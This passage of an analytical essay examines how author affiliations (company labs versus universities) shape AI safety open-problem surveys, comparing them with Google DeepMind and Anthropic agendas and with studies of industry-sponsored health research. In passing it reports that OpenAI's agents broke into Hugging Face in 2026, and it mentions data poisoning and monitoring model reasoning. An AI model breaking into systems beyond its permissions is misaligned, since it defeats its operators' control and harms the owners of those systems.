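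University affiliations raise the same problem to a lesser degree. Companies pay for some professors' research and give others free access to models, but a title page doesn't show this. Readers worried about influence would learn more from a short funding line for each author than from the affiliation.

### Why do lab staff join some papers and not others?

The lead authors rarely explain why some groups are missing from their author lists. Differences in expertise can't fully explain the absences, because RLHF came largely out of companies, and Casper and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as its users. If leads simply recruited the people who knew most about a topic, the RLHF survey would have had several authors from company labs.

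The survey has no lab authors partly because Anwar, who led it, and colleagues wanted an academic lineup as an alternative to the companies' research agendas. The survey doesn't state that they turned any lab staff away.

The subject may also have put lab staff off. Casper and colleagues criticise the method that the companies relied on for their main products, and propose standards for auditing and for disclosing how a company used it. An employee who co-authored the paper would have been asking their own employer to publish more about its training methods. Some would be glad to, but that is awkward without a manager's support, and many companies want to approve what their staff publish.

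Confidentiality is the reason with the most published support, though nobody has offered it to explain an author list. Casper and Mindermann encourage competitors to cooperate on safety research, except in "areas of sensitive intellectual property". Interpretability mostly falls outside those areas. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published a lot of research on it, and a tool for seeing inside a network doesn't reveal how to train a better one. The details of feedback data and training are much closer to what the companies sell. A lab author on an RLHF survey might also know that colleagues had partly solved a problem but not be allowed to tell the co-authors.

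Disclaimers probably make it easier for lab staff to take part, because a company's lawyers will more readily approve an employee's name on a paper that plainly doesn't speak for the company. The note on the interpretability review covers its authors and their institutions, and the Singapore contributors express views in their individual capacities. The notes on the governance and risk management surveys, which have no lab authors, don't mention employers. These four papers are only weak evidence of a link.

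A recent paper shows that all of these obstacles can be overcome. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) discusses whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. It is a policy paper, not an open-problem survey, and its 22 authors are unusually senior. They include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Barto and the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

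By the same rule as before, two authors were at frontier labs, one was at another company, 13 were at universities and five were at nonprofits. One author's affiliation was unclear. Korinek counts as a university author because Virginia is the first of his affiliations. If he were counted under Anthropic, four of the 22 would be from industry, a larger share than in any of the surveys except the interpretability review.

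The subject is as sensitive for the labs as RLHF was. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report to governments and outside auditors on how far they have automated their own research. Their paper, which has an OpenAI author, also describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. In arguing for reporting, they point out that much of the necessary data exists only inside the companies, which may help explain why it was useful to have lab authors.

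Seniority is probably part of the explanation. A co-founder can judge for himself what his company will tolerate, and has much less to fear from a manager than a junior researcher does. The paper also came out in a month when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for the industry to pace its progress, so signing it departed less from company policy than signing a critical survey would have in 2023. A lead author who wants lab staff on a survey may therefore have more success asking someone senior.

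## Does the mix of authors change which problems are listed?

Anwar and colleagues think the mix of authors affects which problems a survey lists. They offered their academic team as an alternative to the companies' research agendas and as a sign that universities can still contribute. Their survey fits both aims, since four of its questions concern corporate power, including one on how that power affects academia, policy and research. But these questions could reflect the lead author's interests or the survey's purpose rather than where its authors work.

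### What did Anwar and colleagues leave out?

Anwar and colleagues left speculative challenges to other papers and limited their survey to language models. The limit to language models excluded several older areas of safety research, including agent foundations (mathematical work on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions), systems that can be proven safe, and most of cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together.

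The survey's purpose explains these omissions better than a lack of expertise does. A doctoral student choosing a topic needs a problem that a supervisor will accept as real, and a disputed scenario about future systems is a risky choice. The author list included people who could have written some of the missing sections. David Krueger, the senior author, co-wrote a 2020 agenda on AI and threats to human survival, which is one of the two papers the survey recommends on speculative challenges. Lewis Hammond, another author, works on cooperative AI.

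The authors' backgrounds seem to matter more for the balance between technical and social problems. According to Anwar and colleagues, 13 of their 18 challenges are fully technical, as one would expect from a team made up mostly of machine learning researchers. But counting challenges understates the social side. Of the 214 numbered questions, 34 belong to the challenge on governance, nearly three times the average of 12 per challenge, and 15 belong to the challenge on jobs, inequality and education. These two challenges make up 11 per cent of the list but contain 23 per cent of the questions. The survey's economist, law professor and governance researchers may therefore have influenced it more than one would infer from the count of challenges.

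Anwar and colleagues also admit that their discussion of governance concentrates on the United States, Europe and China. Almost all the authors worked in North America or Europe, which could explain this. But those three places had also produced most of the AI laws and policies that existed in early 2024, so a team from Brazil or Kenya might have spent many pages on them too.

### How do the surveys compare with company agendas?

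Two company agendas from 2025 can be compared with the surveys. Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April, with 30 authors. It sets out how a developer could prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. It lists four kinds of risk and concentrates on two: misuse, where a person uses the system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system acts against its developer's intentions.

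Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* in January. Members of its Alignment Science team described problems they thought important, which the team sorted into groups such as testing models, supervising them and defending them against attack. The team wrote it for outside researchers who want to do work that AI developers would find useful.

The table covers these two agendas and three of the surveys. "Yes" means the paper has a question, proposal or passage devoted to the topic, "partly" means the topic comes up as part of something else, and "no" means none of the main sections deals with it, though there may be a passing remark.

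| Topic | Casper and colleagues (RLHF) | Anwar and colleagues (language models) | Sharkey and colleagues (interpretability) | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by companies | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Outside access to models | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Corporate influence | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Problems that need a frontier model to study | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
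| Long-term or theoretical problems | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

*Disclosure.* Casper and colleagues propose disclosure standards that they think would make companies that use RLHF easier to hold to account. Anwar and colleagues include disclosure among the practices that rules on AI development should cover, and ask how developers could share what they know about responsible development and how those practices could become legally binding. Sharkey and colleagues are marked "partly" because they deal with only one kind of disclosure, incident reporting. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents, and interpretability tools might help detect them. Both company agendas deal with technical work and have no section on what companies should publish.

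*Outside access.* Sharkey and colleagues point out that an auditor who could probe a network directly would find rare but serious errors more easily than one who could only watch its behaviour. Anwar and colleagues want independent monitoring and audits of how companies develop and deploy their models. They also suggest that governments use their influence over computing power to strengthen independent academic research. Casper and colleagues propose audits, which need some access to the model. Google DeepMind's agenda instead covers restricting access so that dangerous users can't reach dangerous abilities. Anthropic's agenda invites outsiders to do research but doesn't cover what access companies should give them.

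*Corporate influence.* Anwar and colleagues devote a subsection to lobbying and to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. They also criticise the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for falsely telling a UK parliamentary committee in 2023 that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Casper and colleagues mention only that cost pressure will push companies to cut corners, for example by collecting free feedback from users, who may supply biased or poisoned data. In Google DeepMind's agenda, commercial pressure would come under structural risks, which arise from how people, organisations and AI systems interact, but the agenda doesn't address these risks in detail. Anthropic's agenda has no group of problems on the subject.

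Google DeepMind's agenda depends on testing a developer's strongest models for dangerous abilities and protecting those models from theft. The others also raise problems that need a frontier model, along with many that cost less to study. Anwar and colleagues ask whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned data, and answering that would require large models to test. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to scale up methods that work on small networks. Casper and colleagues worry about supervising systems that outperform their human evaluators, though researchers can partly imitate this by giving non-experts tasks that are too hard for them. Anthropic's agenda is for outsiders, who can start on many of its problems with smaller or publicly available models.

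*Long-term or theoretical problems.* Sharkey and colleagues call for better theory about how to split a neural network into meaningful parts, and hope that interpretability can settle whether some feared catastrophes are realistic. Anwar and colleagues include theory about what language models can compute but leave out agent foundations. Google DeepMind's team plans for systems more capable than people. It also leaves out agent foundations, as well as formal mathematical methods, but says such research is worth funding because it could prove useful later. Anthropic's team wrote about catastrophic risks from future systems, but nearly all of its proposals are experiments that researchers could start now. For Casper and colleagues, the long-term problem is again how to supervise systems that exceed human abilities.

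In the first three rows, the documents divide neatly by whether a company published them, not by whether lab staff were among the authors. The interpretability review has lab authors and still covers all three topics at least partly. In the last row, an academic team and a company team made almost the same choice about agent foundations because both wanted work that people could act on soon.

### What else could explain the difference?

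Five documents are too few to rule out coincidence. If three cover a topic and two don't, the two that don't will be the company agendas one time in ten by chance. Three rows with this pattern aren't three separate tests, because a group that worries about disclosure will probably also worry about outside access and corporate influence.

The documents also differ in purpose. Google DeepMind's authors describe how to make an AI system safe, and both companies' titles include the word "technical", so readers wouldn't expect a chapter on whether the company lobbies the government. Still, a company chooses to publish a technical agenda, and if every company does so, outsiders are left to raise the questions about companies.

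A paper's subject also affects which problems it lists. Companies relied on RLHF, so a critical survey of it was likely to cover what they should disclose. Interpretability leads naturally to audits because auditors are among the people who would use the tools. Publication dates explain less, since the interpretability review and Anthropic's recommendations came out in the same month.

Funders don't explain the pattern well either. Schmidt Sciences, which funded the interpretability review, also gave feedback at various stages, according to the acknowledgements. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, yet the review includes the passage on corporate conflicts of interest.

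Stephen Casper's influence is the hardest factor to rule out. He co-wrote all three surveys but neither company agenda. In 2024, he was the first author of a paper arguing that auditors need more access to a model than sending it questions and reading the answers. Both Anwar and colleagues and Sharkey and colleagues cite it. The interpretability review's subsection on social problems also relies several times on earlier work that Casper co-wrote. Perhaps the surveys cover disclosure and access because one author, or a small group who had worked on audits together, kept raising them. The five documents aren't enough to test this, because Casper co-wrote every one that was written outside a company.

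So the table shows an association between who published a document and what is in it, and several causes could produce that association.

### How could the mix of authors affect the list?

There are three plausible mechanisms, and they call for different remedies.

**Authors propose what they work on.** An interpretability researcher suggests interpretability problems and an economist suggests economic ones. This doesn't require a bad motive, since people know the gaps in their own field best. Anthropic's agenda is the clearest case, because its editors asked members of one team which problems they thought important. Most of the resulting proposals are experiments on language models, the kind of work the team does. In the language model survey, Korinek and the governance researchers also fit this pattern. Krueger and Hammond fit it less well, since the survey omits subjects they had written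 about or were working on. If authors propose what they work on, their field matters more than their employer, and a lead can get a broader list by recruiting from more fields.

**Employers restrict what staff may sign.** An author might think a problem belongs on the list but be unable to put their name to it. The best evidence comes from people who changed employers. David Lindner and Anca Dragan signed the RLHF survey, which proposes disclosure standards, when they were at ETH Zurich and Berkeley. Samuel Albanie advised on the language model survey from Cambridge. All three co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda, which has no section on disclosure. Their expertise can't have changed much in a year or two, so people's tendency to propose their own work doesn't explain the difference.

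A rule at Google DeepMind would explain it, but so would the agenda's narrower purpose. The three may also never have cared much about the parts of the earlier surveys that dealt with companies.

The interpretability review and the 2026 paper on automating AI research are both evidence against a complete ban. The 2026 paper raises the idea of mandatory reporting by companies, and an OpenAI employee signed it. But a restriction could be subtler. Sharkey and colleagues criticise corporate conduct mostly in general terms. The only frontier lab whose safety policy they fault by name is OpenAI, for lacking detail about specific measures, and none of them is listed as working there. This is one example, and OpenAI's policy may have been the obvious one to cite, but a reader could look for the same pattern in other papers with lab authors.

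**Leads choose co-authors who share their view.** In this case, the lead plans the survey first and picks co-authors who fit the plan. If Anwar had wanted a survey that was critical of companies, he would have had little reason to invite someone who thought the criticism unfair. Adding five lab employees who already agreed with him would then change the list of problems very little. To change it more, someone other than the lead would have to choose the authors, as governments and scientific leaders do for the climate panel.

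A fairly simple experiment could separate these mechanisms. Researchers would pick, for example, 40 people from company labs and 40 from universities, using a fixed rule such as recent publications on safety, so that no lead author chose them. Each person would anonymously list ten open problems, then say which of them they would sign their name to.

- If the two groups' anonymous lists differ, people propose what they know or care about.
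- If lab staff list disclosure anonymously but won't sign for it, their employers probably restrict them, or they fear that they might.
- If the two groups agree both times, differences between published surveys probably come from the leads.

People may not trust a promise of anonymity, and 80 volunteers could differ from those who decline. But the study would take much less work than writing one of the surveys.

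### What do company and university researchers publish?

Larger studies avoid the problem of comparing only five documents, but none of them looks at open-problem surveys. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research with the help of a language model. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician" or "misinformation".

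They divided credit for papers with authors from more than one organization, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Counted this way, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. About 6 per cent of the university papers and 4 per cent of the company papers dealt with the high-risk areas. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not only the safety papers.

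The overall gap is small, but it is larger on some topics. The table gives the counts from Strauss and colleagues and also shows them as rates, because the universities published more than twice as many papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
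| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

University researchers wrote about medicine and misinformation nearly three times as often as company researchers did. Company researchers wrote about accuracy twice as often, perhaps because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up. If authors tend to propose problems they work on, a survey by company staff would probably cover reliability more and misinformation less than a survey by academics.

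The row on disclosure is more surprising, because company researchers wrote about disclosure, audits and standards about as often as university researchers did. This doesn't fit the idea that companies keep their staff away from the subject. But there are only seven company papers, so two or three more or fewer would change the comparison. A company paper on how to document a model is also different from a call to require companies to document theirs.

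Strauss and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between companies and universities in research on ethics and bias, which they say only academics now pay attention to. Only around 15 to 35 per cent of the papers on testing dealt substantively with systems already in use, and the share was about the same for both groups. That estimate is rough because they used two chatbots to classify the papers, and both left many unclassified.

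The study has other weaknesses. Its keyword search misses papers that use different words, so a paper on "persuasion" counts but one on "manipulation" may not. The collection also lacks complete data for an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues belong to the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies give outside researchers more data, so they have their own point of view.

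Published papers also leave out research that companies keep private. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite press reports that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. This somewhat supports the idea that employers restrict their staff. Strauss and colleagues add that academics who work with companies often need the company's approval to publish, so an author with a university affiliation can face the same restriction as an employee.

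Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the companies' choice of topics: commercial incentives, and a belief that the greatest danger comes from future systems that act on their own. They say this belief spread into academia through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford, so a professor and a company employee who share it might list much the same problems.

### Does an author's field matter more than their employer?

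Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They chose the safety papers partly by searching the work of 35 labs and individual researchers, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

Only the ethics papers discussed how to involve the people a system affects, and they contained most of the work on recourse, meaning a way to challenge an automated decision. Only the safety papers covered tracing circuits inside neural networks, monitoring a model's written reasoning, or preparing for a world with AGI. Both communities worried about transparency and weak governance, but in different ways. Ethics researchers mostly wanted governance to establish who is accountable, while safety researchers mostly wanted it to make systems reliable.

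The two communities also rarely engage with each other's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper dealt with the other field's positions and combined that field's ideas with its own. They put 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category they call disengagement. Many of these mention the other field, but only in passing. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems, 72 placed them side by side, and 32 attacked the other side's way of thinking.

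These numbers have two limitations. The ethics papers come from conferences devoted to ethics and fairness, so the study was bound to find more about fairness in them. The researchers also checked a sample of the model's scores by hand, but their agreement with the model was only moderate until they read its reasons and changed some of their own judgments. The substantial agreement they reached afterward is therefore not an independent check.

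Even so, the study suggests that inviting people from the ethics conferences might change the list of problems more than replacing university safety researchers with company ones. Anwar and colleagues went some way towards a different list, with subsections on bias, overreliance and how poorly language models serve speakers of some languages. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't compare employers, so their study can't show whether company staff in either community choose different problems from their academic colleagues. That would be hard to measure, because affiliations can change and overlap. Kasirzadeh, for example, advised on the language model survey while at the University of Edinburgh and now lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

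### What happened when industry paid for health research?

Health researchers have studied industry's effect on research topics for much longer. Alice Fabbri and three colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2018 in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*. They found 36 studies of three kinds:

- Nineteen compared research topics by who paid for the work. Industry tended to favour products, processes and activities that it could sell.
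- Seven examined companies' internal documents, which described strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions.
- Ten used surveys or interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 per cent concerned physical activity, and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Physical activity does affect obesity and diabetes, so the individual projects may have been sound. The bias is in what the whole collection leaves out, and a reader can't detect it by checking projects one at a time. A list of open problems can be biased in the same way even if every item is reasonable.

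Like the table of five documents, the comparison between sponsors shows only an association. Companies may choose scientists who are already interested in exercise, just as lead authors may choose like-minded co-authors. The internal documents are better evidence of cause, because they record what the companies intended. Researchers studying AI companies have no archive like the one available to tobacco researchers. *The ‘snowball effect’*, an article on alcohol industry funding, reports that American lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of tobacco companies' files.

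Researchers disagree about whether industry distorts academic research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some studies found a bias towards private needs while others found no significant change. It gives two reasons to doubt both sets of findings. Many of the studies asked researchers for their impressions, and people may not notice what influences them. The studies also looked for direct links such as sponsorship, so they could miss an effect on people with no link to a company.

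This indirect effect could matter a lot in AI safety. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers averaged 22. When companies choose a topic, a large audience follows it, and academics then write papers about it and list its unsolved problems. The RLHF survey is probably an example. A count of industry authors would miss this influence.

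Health research is an imperfect comparison. Company staff may be under tighter control than sponsored academics, because an employer can refuse permission to publish, while a sponsor can refuse the next grant. But a company has less reason to interfere with a survey than with a drug trial, because a list of open problems can't directly raise its sales the way a trial can, unless the survey calls for rules that would cost the company money.

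### Do lab authors know about problems that outsiders can't see?

The best argument for including lab staff is that they have seen evidence that outsiders have not. Companies hold the records of how people use their systems, the reports of what went wrong, the data they used to adjust each model and the results of internal tests. Strauss and colleagues make this point to argue for more access, but it also means a university team may leave out a serious problem that it has never come across. Anwar and colleagues concede that most knowledge about responsible development is confined to AI companies.

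Interpretability shows how limited access can shape research. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that most methods need direct access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the powerful models that cause the most concern are often proprietary. Publicly available models solve only part of the problem because the largest are too expensive for most academic labs to experiment on, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). Academics therefore tend to study smaller models, and they may list the problems they find there. Someone who works with the largest models every day could say which of those problems disappear with size and which new ones replace them.

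Lab staff could also remove problems from a list. An outsider may include a problem that companies have already solved, and a co-author from a lab can say that it isn't worth a dissertation, even if they can't explain why. No published survey shows how often this happens.

University authors also have interests. They would benefit from the better access to models, computing power for academics and funding for independent audits that they request in these surveys. The requests may be justified, but having no company authors does not make a list neutral. A lab author who thinks a proposal for outside access would create a security risk could make the others explain how to avoid it.

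People who know about a problem may not be free to describe it. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies with the most complete data on deployed systems have the least incentive to publicly study the harms those systems cause. A lab author might therefore improve the pages on training or testing but not mention an incident known only inside their company, and the co-authors would have no way to tell.

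Lead authors can get some of this knowledge without adding company names to the title page. They can show lab staff an early outline, as Anwar did, or use what companies have already published. Anthropic's team said it wanted to see progress on many of the directions on its list but lacked the capacity to pursue them. A survey that drew on that list would include problems that insiders consider neglected. To learn about problems a company would rather not mention, a lead author would need to talk to staff in confidence or to a former employee.
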